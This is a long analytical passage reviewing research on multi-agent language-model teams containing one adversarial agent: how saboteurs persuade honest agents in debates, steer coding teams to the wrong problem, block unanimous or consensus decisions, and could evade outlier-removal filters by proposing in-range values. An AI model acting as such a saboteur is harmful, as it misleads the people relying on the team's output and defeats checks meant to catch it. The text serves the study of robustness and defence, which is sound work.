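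More rounds of debate can lower accuracy even without an adversary. *M3MAD-Bench* found that additional rounds left accuracy roughly flat, with a slight decline on mathematics problems after the first few. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal reasoning with copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as debates went from one round to five but rose modestly as teams grew from two agents to five. Wynn and colleagues saw accuracy fall during debates even where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

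*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with reflection, in which agents reconsider their answers. Debate produced limited gains in accuracy and more cases in which every agent agreed on a wrong answer. In twelve-round debates, the agents' votes became less independent of one another. An adversary that enters a long debate is therefore trying to influence agents that are already moving toward agreement, whether or not their answer is correct.

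The timing of the adversary's arguments also matters. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the honest agents talk for three rounds and largely settle on an answer before the adversary joined for three more. The honest agents were harder to persuade than when the adversary took part from the beginning. Discussion can therefore protect a team if it happens before the adversary speaks, but a team could arrange this only if it already knew which agent was the adversary, in which case it could exclude that agent altogether.

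The same experimenters observed that the first exchange usually did more damage than the second. This held for small teams, such as GPT-3.5 with one honest agent, which lost 51 points in the first exchange and 7 in the second. The order reversed in some larger teams. With three honest agents, GPT-4.1-mini lost 3 points and then 10, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 5 and then 11.

These differences amount to only a few questions and may be noise. If they are real, extra honest agents partly delay persuasion rather than prevent it, and stopping every team after three rounds understates the eventual damage in the larger teams. Running the larger teams for more rounds would show whether the delay is real.

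### How readily a model gives up a correct answer

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) measured susceptibility directly, with one persuader and one listener. The persuader argued for false answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions while the listener rated its agreement on a five-point scale. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally good at persuading, but GPT-4o was more than 50% more resistant to misinformation. On matters of opinion, however, GPT-4o gave way more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini over a long conversation, so a model's susceptibility on one kind of question is a poor guide to its susceptibility on another.

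Most persuaders had their greatest influence in the first two attempts. Listeners also expressed more agreement during the conversation than at the end, when they were reminded of the false claim and asked for a final decision. Bozdag and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier agreement was confusion, because weak persuaders had gradually adopted the listener's position and the listener was agreeing with that. In debates, this is a reason to ask each agent for its answer again before the vote.

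GPT-4o did worse in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), where its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three misleading turns, averaged over seven styles of persuasion. It gave up 51% of the answers it had right at the start, yet its final accuracy was the highest of the nine models. A susceptibility of 51% is beyond the turning point at any starting accuracy, so if it carried over to a debate, adding GPT-4o agents would not help on such questions.

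Models that reason at length before answering appear to resist persuasion better. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that they hold their initial beliefs more firmly than other models, which fits the small losses of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in the team experiments. But the same study found that they persuade others far more effectively when their reasoning is visible. A team of reasoning models that share their full reasoning may therefore be harder to persuade but also face a more persuasive adversary. Most of these measurements predate the strongest models of late 2026, and the more recent result from Ju and colleagues is for a small model.

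GPT-4o gave up half of its correct answers in those one-to-one conversations but, on balance, almost none in the three-agent debates on TruthfulQA. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and the persuaders differed. The difference may also be partly because each honest agent in the debates read an answer from an honest team-mate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B lost 58 points when it faced the adversary alone and 31 when it had one honest team-mate.

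## How honest agents weigh one voice against many

In a debate, an honest agent reads several answers, some of which conflict. It could average them, side with the answer most of its peers give, or judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how many peers support it. The adversary's remaining influence in a large team depends on which of these the honest agents do.

### Averaging and following the majority

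Averaging makes most sense for estimates and rankings. Suppose the honest agents start from the same position and move in each round to the mean of all n positions, while the adversary stays where it is. After one round, they have moved 1/n of the way toward the adversary, so its influence is diluted in proportion to team size. After T rounds, they have moved 1 − (1 − 1/n)^T of the way. In three rounds, the honest agents in a team of three move 70% of the way and those in a team of ten move 27%, but those in the team of ten also pass 70% after twelve rounds (own calculation). More rounds therefore undo the dilution, because the honest agents keep moving toward an adversary that never moves.

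Following the majority is safer. If every honest agent counts its own answer with the others and adopts the most common one, the first vote settles the outcome. The penalty is then the same as in a vote without discussion, and it shrinks as the team grows.

Language models follow majorities less strictly than that. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed models a list of their peers' opinions on a two-way choice and asked which one they wanted to support. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

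P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of peers supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the number of peers. It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. The "majority force" β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and at very high values it always sides with the larger group.

If an honest agent's honest team-mates all back the right answer, then in a team of three it reads one right answer and the adversary's wrong one, so m = 0 and it picks either with probability 0.5, whatever the value of β. With β = 2, its chance of siding with the adversary falls to about 0.12 in a team of five, where it reads three right answers and one wrong one, and to about 0.05 in a team of nine (own calculation).

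Even with no adversary, this agent has a 0.02 chance of choosing the wrong answer on this curve. Above that baseline, the adversary adds 48 percentage points in a team of three, 10 in a team of five and 3 in a team of nine. If its effect had shrunk only in proportion to its share of the team, it would still add 16 points in a team of nine (own calculation). If honest agents behaved this way on real questions, a few extra team-mates would remove most of the adversary's influence.

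### Limits of the majority rule

De Marzo and colleagues measured the rule on a question with no correct answer, using two arbitrary letters as options so that a model would have no reason to prefer either. The agents gave no arguments, had no memory of earlier rounds, and were not told their own current opinion. The 0.5 in a team of three therefore describes an agent with no view of its own, whereas an honest agent in a debate has usually already worked out an answer.

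A later version of the rule allows for a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, many of them political, and fitted

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The new term h is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours the first option. The table shows the chance, under this formula, that an honest agent with β = 2 sides with the adversary when all its honest team-mates back the right answer (own calculation).

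| Team size | Leans to the right answer (h = 0.5) | No leaning (h = 0) | Leans to the wrong answer (h = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 21 | 0.4% | 3% | 17% |

When the model already tends toward the correct answer, an adversary has little effect once the team has five members. If the adversary argues for a misconception the model tends toward, it takes nine agents to reduce the risk to about a quarter, and adding twelve more only lowers it to 17%. This may partly explain why adding agents seemed to help less in debates on popular misconceptions than in debates on ordinary knowledge questions. But the calculation is an extrapolation, because most of the opinion pairs had no correct answer.

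The majority force can also weaken as the list of opinions gets longer. In the 2024 experiments, which covered groups of ten or more, β fell with group size for most models. Llama 3 70B stopped reaching full agreement at around 30 agents and GPT-4o at around 80. By the paper's formula, those sizes correspond to β values of about 1.7 and 2.2 (own calculation). A decline like this could cancel the benefit of extra honest agents. If β dropped from 2 in a team of five to 1.33 in a team of nine, the agent without a leaning would be equally likely to side with the adversary in both teams (own calculation).

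*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found the decline in only three: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It did not appear in DeepSeek's chat model or in the reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. GPT-4o's decline disappeared when Itkin added the number of supporters on each side to the prompt.

Itkin concludes that the models lose track of the balance of opinion in a long list. But GPT-4o showed no decline when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had found that models counted about as well on long lists as on short ones. GPT-4o can apparently count the opinions but does not reliably do so when asked which one it supports.

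This weakness probably matters little against a single adversary. Itkin found that the models could recognize a three-to-one majority at any list length, and that only narrow majorities became harder to recognize. In a team of five, an honest agent sees three honest answers against the adversary's one if the other honest agents agree, and the majority is larger in bigger teams. A long list becomes a problem when the honest agents disagree, because the adversary's answer can then go unnoticed among theirs or decide a close count.

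### Conformity by group size

The formula depends on the balance of opinion, not the number of people behind it, so for a fixed β it gives the same result for one dissenting peer as for eight unanimous ones. Experiments with small groups contradict this. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two applicants was better suited to be a long-haul pilot, told it that others disagreed, and asked for a final choice. GPT-4o changed its choice in 40.2% of trials when one partner disagreed and in 99.9% when a group of eight did.

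Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to see which words it used by itself. They then offered it two of these words and two poor alternatives, and listed other participants who had all chosen whichever of the two words the model had used less often. One participant raised the average use of that word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points.

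These results have mixed implications for dilution. A single voice had almost half the effect of ten, far more than the tenth that headcount would suggest. But each of the first few peers added to the pressure, so the first few honest agents in a team should do more to counter an adversary than their share of the votes suggests. Honest agents beyond about the fifth may add little. However, neither experiment tested a mixed group, and a single voice probably has less influence when several others contradict it.

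The models in these experiments were also choosing between acceptable options, which may have made them more willing to defer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used questions with one correct answer, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic problems. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, switched in 40.8%, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

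With β = 2 and no leaning, the formula would predict 98% conformity in that situation. To get 13.3%, an agent would need a leaning (h) of about 1.5 toward its own answer, stronger than the pull of a unanimous group (own calculation). The 13.3% is an average over questions the models knew well and questions they did not, so a single value of h describes them only roughly. Still, an honest agent that knows the answer should be much harder to move than the original rule implies, even in a team of three.

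### Judging the argument

If honest agents judged only the arguments and ignored how many agents held each view, each would be as easy to persuade in a team of nine as in a team of three. Adding honest agents would then reduce only the influence of the adversary's vote.

Extra honest agents could still help by spotting the flaw in the adversary's argument. If each honest agent had an independent 20% chance of posting a convincing refutation, a team with two honest agents and one adversary would produce at least one refutation 36% of the time, and a team with eight honest agents and one adversary would do so 83% of the time (own calculation). This benefit depends on the other agents recognising a good refutation. It also depends on the honest agents having different blind spots, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model.

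Wynn and colleagues found signs that agents respond to how many others agree with them, as well as to arguments. In their three-agent debates, an agent with a correct answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the others agreed, less likely when one did, and least likely when both did. Question difficulty may explain part of this, because agents tend to disagree on hard questions and are also more likely to abandon a correct answer to them. The pattern is still encouraging for dilution, since each honest agent that starts with the right answer may help the others keep theirs.

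In the same debates, agents seemed to judge arguments poorly. More of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, hoping to make them less inclined to agree with each other. This did not reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases it was followed by more of them. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and the rates varied a lot between models and subjects.

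The sentence-completion experiment shows that agents do pay some attention to content. When ten participants chose a word that the model had never used on its own but that was close in meaning to its favourite, the model's use of that word rose by 30 points. The rise was 24 points for a word somewhat further away in meaning and zero for a word with a largely different meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that the way to change a model's answer is through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. An adversary that never changes its answer can't do that, but it can choose a wrong answer that the honest agents will find believable.

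### A saboteur with the worst possible ranking

The sabotage test by Pappu and colleagues seems to be the most direct evidence for dilution. One saboteur did little damage to teams ranking 15 survival items, whatever the team's size. The saboteur started with the worst possible ranking, while the other members had no special information. The teams had two, four or eight members, which were all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini or half of each. They discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. The two exercises involved a crash landing on the Moon and a fire on a yacht.

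Pappu and colleagues attribute this to a habit of compromise they had seen in a related experiment, in which one team member received the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The others often proposed a middle position instead of adopting the expert's, even when the prompt named the expert and told them to avoid compromise. On the Moon exercise, teams of four that knew who the expert was averaged a total error of 25 places across all items, compared with 15 for the expert alone.

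Larger teams fell further short of their expert across the two survival exercises and a third about choosing a student president, with correlations between team size and the gap ranging from 0.32 to 0.59. In transcripts of the Moon exercise, teams whose members proposed more compromises also fell further short (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose members deferred more came closer (−0.44). The pattern was stronger in the student-president transcripts, but the correlations were not significant in the yacht exercise.

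Pappu and colleagues hypothesise that a team which dilutes an expert's ranking would do the same to a saboteur's. This is plausible, but the transcripts they analysed came from the teams with experts.

The results from teams of two are hard to reconcile with it. If an honest agent averaged its list with an exactly reversed one from the saboteur, every item would end up with an average position of eighth. Breaking the ties at random would give a total error of about 75 places on average, against 112 for the worst possible ranking (own calculation). But the pairs lost little accuracy. Unless the tie-breaking rule happened to favour the honest agent, that agent must have largely dismissed the saboteur's list, perhaps because the list was absurd. In the Moon exercise, for example, the saboteur would have had to argue that oxygen was one of the less useful things to carry.

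A reversed ranking is also unusually easy to cancel by averaging. Suppose the honest agents agree on a ranking, and the team sorts the items by their average position. With two honest agents and one saboteur, the reversed list brings the averages closer together but does not change the team's ranking. A saboteur that copied the honest ranking and moved only the last item to the top would do more damage. The item would rise from 15th to about 10th place in a team of three, and to 14th in a team of nine (own calculation).

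The experiment shows that teams can resist an adversary with an obviously bad proposal, but it gives little evidence about whether they can resist one with a believable wrong answer. It would be more informative to repeat the experiment with an adversary that promotes one or two poor choices and defends them sensibly.

The results for experts may be better evidence on dilution than the sabotage test. The expert started with a sensible ranking and real influence, and it seems to have lost more of that influence in larger teams. An adversary whose ranking looked equally sensible might also lose more influence in larger teams, but probably less than the expert did, because experts often compromised and an adversary would not. Teams whose experts accommodated the others more fell further short of the expert's own score, with a correlation of 0.58 on the Moon exercise.

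### When most honest agents are wrong

Everything that weakens a lone adversary also weakens a lone honest agent with the right answer. If most of the team starts out wrong, following the majority keeps it wrong, and adding honest agents who share the mistake makes it harder to correct.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested how far one dissenter can move a group that seems to agree. Each group had 20 agents discussing a policy such as a compulsory return to the office, and 16 of them had instructions to oppose it privately. In public, 64% to 94% of these opponents made supportive or neutral statements, depending on the model. YS then added a message from someone who openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios; for GPT-4o, it rose that much in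 48%.

Most of the group already agreed with this dissenter, so it had a much easier task than an adversary facing a team that knows the right answer. Its failure suggests that one voice has little effect against an apparent consensus. But the policy questions had no correct answer, and the prompts told the opponents that they wanted to fit in. Even without those instructions, the opponents conformed between 52% and 92% of the time.

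In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues did not find this effect in language models. When they labelled the wrong majority as members of the model's own group, conformity was 16.7%. It was 16.4% when one other member of that group answered correctly, and 21.4% when the correct answer came from a member of a rival group. A single honest agent with the right answer may therefore do little to correct an error its team-mates share.

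Mansuri, Wang and colleagues worked out when a correct minority can still win in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (2026). Their model starts with a team in which nearly everyone is wrong and follows the few agents that are right. In each round, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. If it does, it then adopts that answer as its own view with probability a. If it speaks up, others reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads to the right answer.

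The correct minority grows if it gains more agents through open dissent than it loses through conformity, that is, if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca. This gives a critical rate of withholding:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can recover if agents hide their dissent less than 55% of the time. The limit would rise to 75% if hiding a view changed the agent's own mind less often, at a = 0.2 (own calculation).

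Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on a task where agents had to pool private clues to find the right answer. The further a team was above its critical rate, the less discussion improved its accuracy. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer almost eliminated the benefit of discussion.

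Reasoning models stayed above the critical rate under every instruction. They hid their dissent less often than other models but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and they corrected wrong answers more often with reasoning switched off. This seems to conflict with the findings of Soffer and colleagues, whose models conformed half as much when they reasoned first. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can use reasoning to check its answer to a science question, but it has good reason to give weight to other agents' answers when they hold clues it lacks.

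The harm an adversary does in such a team depends on what would have happened without it. If the honest agents would have stayed wrong anyway, the adversary does almost no harm at any team size. But if discussion would have corrected them, an adversary that backs the majority's mistake can keep the team from reaching the right answer, because it replaces an agent that would have objected.

In the same model, once every honest agent has the right answer, the adversary has less influence in a larger team. An agent that states its own view reconsiders with a probability proportional to the share of its peers that disagree. A lone adversary is a third of an honest agent's peers in a team of four, but a ninth in a team of ten. If agents always reconsider when every peer disagrees, and reach the right answer 80% of the time when they reconsider, the adversary causes each honest agent to switch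 to a wrong answer with a probability of 6.7% per round in the team of four and 2.2% in the team of ten (own calculation).

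## Joint work and agreement, where a majority may not protect

In a vote, honest agents that answer correctly can outnumber an adversary. But a team that writes a single program has no separate answers to count, and a team that must agree unanimously can't overrule anyone. In either case, an adversary may do as much harm in a large team as in a small one.

### One product from many agents

Suppose that each agent writes one part of a program, which works only if every part works. If an honest agent's part works 95% of the time, an all-honest team of three succeeds 86% of the time and a team of six 74%. If an adversary breaks one part, both teams always fail. The adversary therefore lowers the success rate by 86 percentage points in the smaller team and 74 in the larger one, but the drop is smaller only because the larger honest team fails more often by itself (own calculation). Compromise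 may have limited the saboteur's effect on the rankings that Pappu and colleagues studied, but it doesn't help here because a mixture of a working program and a broken one is usually broken.

Extra honest agents can still help protect the team if its members can correct one another. They can find and fix the adversary's faults, much as they might refute its arguments in a debate.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six team designs running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points on coding, 9.9 on mathematics and 4.7 on translation. Scores fell by 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 5.5 in teams where a higher-level agent compared several versions of the answer. Team size seems to have been a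 poor predictor of safety, since one of the chains had five agents, as many as any team in the study. But Huang and colleagues didn't vary the size of a given design, so their results can't show how much extra members would have helped.

In a three-agent chain for writing code, a faulty coder lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. With a fourth, honest agent that read and corrected every message, the attacked team scored 74.4% and the clean team 76.4%. The penalty fell from 32.9 points to 2.0, whereas it would have fallen only to 24.7 if it had shrunk in proportion to the faulty coder's share of the team (own calculation). However, telling the original agents to challenge the work they received, without adding a fourth, cut the penalty almost as much, to 3.9 points, so the team mostly needed someone to check the work, which its existing members could do.

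The faulty agent's role also mattered. In two of the designs, Huang and colleagues compared a faulty agent that directed the work with one that wrote the code. Accuracy was lower when the faulty agent directed the work, at 25.3% compared with 29.3% in one design and 22.0% compared with 26.8% in the other, probably because the other agents checked their work against instructions that were already wrong.

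### Coding teams of two to six agents

In an open discussion, an adversary can redirect the work without being in charge. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied an adversary that steers a team from the assigned programming problem to a related one. The honest agents may then write good code for the wrong problem. These teams chose their final answer by voting, which offers little protection once most members have switched to the other problem.

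Xie and colleagues tested teams of two to six agents on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, always with one adversary and two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell steadily as the team grew, from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. If they used 100 problems, as in their main experiments, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the fall is too large to attribute to chance (own calculation). They concluded that larger teams are more susceptible.

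That conclusion requires results for all-honest teams at each size, which they did not report. Their main experiments include only one all-honest score for this kind of team, 84%, compared with 51% with the adversary. If honest teams of three and six both scored 84%, the drop caused by the adversary grew from 28 points to 53. The drop would have shrunk only if an honest team of six scored below 59%, and proportional dilution would require a score of 45% (own calculation).

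Honest teams can get worse as they grow. On the hardest tasks in *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents coordinate, teams of 50 or more did worse than a single agent with access to all the data. A similar decline seems less likely among six agents solving short problems. When Xie and colleagues removed agents that a detector had flagged as malicious, accuracy on HumanEval fell. They suggest that coding teams benefit from having more members, which would make a large decline in honest teams harder to explain. But the detector made mistakes, so some of the removed agents may have been honest.

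The adversary's penalty therefore probably grew with team size, though the data do not show by how much. The amount of discussion may also have been the cause, since six agents speaking in turn for two rounds produce twelve messages and three produce six. Accuracy also fell when Xie and colleagues kept the team at three and added rounds.

### A wrong result or no result

A team that solves the wrong problem delivers a wrong result, which the user may not notice. An adversary can also keep a team from delivering anything. Accuracy counts both outcomes as failures, but the penalty can be split into two parts:

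P(n) = [W_A(n) − W_H(n)] + [N_A(n) − N_H(n)]

Here W is the share of tasks with a wrong result and N is the share with no result. The subscript A marks the team with an adversary, and H marks the all-honest team.

The decision rule affects what kind of harm the adversary does. The table compares three rules for a team of nine that votes once on a two-option question, where each honest agent is right 70% of the time (own calculation).

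| Votes needed | Team | Right | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (5 of 9) | All honest | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Majority (5 of 9) | One adversary | 80.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Two thirds (6 of 9) | All honest | 73.0% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Two thirds (6 of 9) | One adversary | 55.2% | 5.8% | 39.0% |
| All nine | All honest | 4.0% | under 0.1% | 96.0% |
| All nine | One adversary | 0% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

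All of the harm under a majority rule is wrong answers, while most of the harm under a two-thirds rule is indecision. If a person can settle the undecided questions, the stricter rule may be the better choice, because under attack it lets through 5.8% wrong answers instead of 19.4%. If nobody can, the adversary can easily stop the team's work.

Under unanimity, an adversary that never votes for the right answer prevents a right result, however many honest agents there are. The penalty in the table is only 4 points because nine agents voting once would rarely all agree anyway. If discussion led an honest team to agree unanimously on the right answer in 80% of cases, the penalty would be 80 points at any team size.

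When a verdict must be unanimous, a single holdout can block it without persuading anyone. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror wins over the other eleven. Of 18 runs, 17 ended without a verdict. Twelve runs began with eleven votes for guilty and one against, and none of those produced a verdict. When the jurors ran on GPT-4o, about one vote changed per run, so a majority vote would have convicted the defendant every time.

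The lone dissenter in these runs argued in good faith, but an adversary could have blocked the verdict in the same way. Ersoz ran each condition only three times, and the jurors' assigned personalities may have made them unusually stubborn.

A team can agree unanimously and still be wrong. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined debates that end as soon as all agents agree, and found that 17.4% of the answers reached this way on engineering questions were wrong. Requiring unanimity therefore lets an adversary block a decision without removing the errors that honest agents share.

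### Honest groups that cannot agree

Language-model agents often fail to agree even without an adversary. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one number. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. An agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

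Of 600 games with only honest agents, 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. It was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Mentioning possible adversaries in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were present. In Amayuelas and colleagues' debates, by contrast, warnings generally helped honest agents.

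Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games with each number of adversaries. Valid agreement became much rarer. Most failed games ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result. With one adversary in a group of nine, six votes were enough to stop the game, so the eight honest agents could stop it without the adversary. The adversary must therefore have done its harm by preventing the honest agents from agreeing or by making them unsure whether they had agreed.

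The small number of invalid results is only weak evidence that adversaries cannot corrupt a decision. These adversaries were told to prevent agreement, and running out of time counted as a win for them. An adversary told to steer the group toward a particular number might have behaved differently. The number of honest agents also stayed at eight throughout the attacks, so the experiment doesn't test dilution.

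### Adding honest agents to the number game

Ju and colleagues did test it in a similar game with four to eight honest agents. The agents started at random positions on a line and succeeded once all the honest ones stood at the same position. The adversary's position didn't count, so the adversary could do harm only by influencing the others. For each group size, a control game replaced the adversary with another honest agent and kept the same starting positions. Each condition had four series of 200 games, each run with a different random seed.

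The table shows how often the honest agents agreed within 20 rounds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the four seeds, in percentage points. The last column counts the adversary as part of the team, so team size runs from five to nine (own calculation).

| Honest agents | With another honest agent | With the adversary | Loss | Loss under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
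| 4 | 56.1% ± 14.7 | 23.0% ± 8.4 | 33.1 points | 33.1 points |
| 5 | 45.3% ± 8.4 | 19.4% ± 11.5 | 25.9 points | 27.6 points |
| 6 | 44.4% ± 14.1 | 20.6% ± 11.1 | 23.7 points | 23.6 points |
| 7 | 46.8% ± 15.1 | 19.3% ± 10.0 | 27.5 points | 20.7 points |
| 8 | 48.7% ± 15.8 | 22.9% ± 14.7 | 25.8 points | 18.4 points |

The loss ranged from 23.7 to 33.1 points, with no steady trend. Groups under attack agreed about as often with eight honest agents as with four. The loss was smaller with eight because the control groups agreed less often.

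The results vary too much between seeds to show whether adding honest agents dilutes the loss. The loss was 7.3 points lower with eight honest agents than with four, but the standard error of that change is about 14 points. Proportional dilution would have lowered the loss by 14.7 points, so the results are compatible with both proportional dilution and none (own calculation, treating all conditions as independent). A separate test with five honest agents and different starting positions gave a loss of 20.6 points instead of 25.9, with a standard deviation of 17.5 across seeds.

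Stubborn agents also made up a smaller share of the larger groups. Ju and colleagues gave the honest agents personalities, starting with one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral agent, and added only neutral or suggestible agents to form larger groups. The control games allow for this difference at each size, but the trend across sizes still combines the effects of group size and personality.

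With more time, the results look more like dilution. After 50 rounds, the attack lowered the agreement rate by 29.4 points with four honest agents and by 17.0 with eight, close to the 16.3 that proportional dilution would give. But the gap narrowed mostly because the control groups' agreement rate fell from 64.4% to 55.4%, while the rate under attack rose only from 35.0% to 38.4% (own calculation). At every group size, more than 60% of the attacked games had no agreement after 50 rounds.

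Ju and colleagues found that the attack works in larger groups, but they enlarged the group only in the number game. Their debate experiment always had three honest agents. The game also counts any shared position as success, so an adversary that led everyone to a position of its own choosing would appear harmless.

### Changing how agents reach agreement

In classical theory, a fully connected group can always agree if fewer than a third of its members are adversaries. This result guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and language-model agents do not necessarily follow one. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked fifteen honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to agree on a number. With two adversaries, well below the theoretical limit, the honest agents agreed in 80%, 10% or 0% of games, depending on the model's randomness setting. Each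 figure comes from only ten games.

In one test, a script removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each honest agent chose its next number. The honest agents then agreed in all ten games, whether there were no adversaries, two or four. When they had to sort out the proposals themselves, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively. The filter helped even without adversaries, which suggests that part of the problem was the honest agents' own difficulty in converging.

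The filter was well suited to these adversaries, which pushed their proposals toward the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter also works by removing the highest and lowest proposals, and proposals in a discussion about code have no such order.

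## Errors shared by copies of the same model

A majority protects against one wrong vote because honest agents make different mistakes. But many teams consist of copies of a single model, which tend to fail on the same questions. This could weaken the protection, because the honest team may stop getting more accurate as it grows, and an argument that persuades one copy may persuade most of the others.

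### Why copies fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every copy therefore lacks any fact that the training data left out and is prone to the same popular misconceptions. Their answers still vary because a model chooses each word partly at random, but this randomness can't supply knowledge the model never had. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) lists shared architecture and training data among the reasons debating agents make correlated errors, and warns that such debates can become echo chambers in which a wrong majority prevails.

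In an experiment in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered the same 150 questions 16 times, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was right, so no method of counting the votes could have produced the right answer.

### The limit on majority voting

Let p be the probability that a copy answers a particular question correctly. The earlier calculations for independent voters used the same p for every question. With copies of one model, p may be 0.95 on one question and 0.2 on the next.

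On any given question, copies that answer separately are close to independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested this with 500 competition mathematics problems, each of which the small model Llama 3.2 1B had answered 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on each problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce, and the estimated within-problem correlation was 0.0007. Copies fail together because they all have the same low probability of answering certain questions correctly.

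The jury theorem therefore applies to each question separately. A very large team will almost certainly vote correctly on questions where p is above one half and incorrectly on those where it is below, so as n grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which p is below one half.

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on 80% of questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. One copy is right 78% of the time. A majority vote of five copies is right 82.6% of the time, but with nine copies the figure is 81.9%, and it falls toward 80% as the team grows (own calculation). Adding copies beyond five barely improves accuracy on the questions the model usually gets right, and it lowers accuracy on the others because a larger team is less likely to reach a correct majority by luck.

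As copies are added, the majority's error rate approaches its limit more slowly when p, the chance that each copy answers the question correctly, is close to one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when p is above one half, the majority of n copies is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). This bound guarantees an error rate of 5% or less with 17 copies at p = 0.8, but only with about 600 at p = 0.55 (own calculation). The paper also proves that a shared cause of error leaves a permanent error rate only if it can push p below one half. If it makes a question harder but p stays above one half, the error rate still approaches zero as copies are added.

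A more sophisticated rule for combining votes may not help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves the same kind of limit for two-option questions where agents share a source of error. In its symmetric version, where all agents are equally accurate, majority vote is the best possible rule.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote, which raises the limit on the vote's accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B was right more than half the time on 20% of the mathematics problems, but the right answer was its most common answer on 45%. The accuracy of a vote among its answers reached 45% at about 64 answers and then barely changed, even though at least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that the best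 accuracy of a very large voting team depends only on how deceptive the questions are.

### The effective number of votes

One common way to express the overlap between agents is the number of independent voters that would give an equally steady result. The statistician Leslie Kish devised the formula for surveys, in which members of one household tend to give similar answers:

effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

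Here γ is the correlation between two agents' correctness across questions. If each agent is right on a share p̄ of the questions, and two agents are both right on a share q, then

γ = (q − p̄²)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

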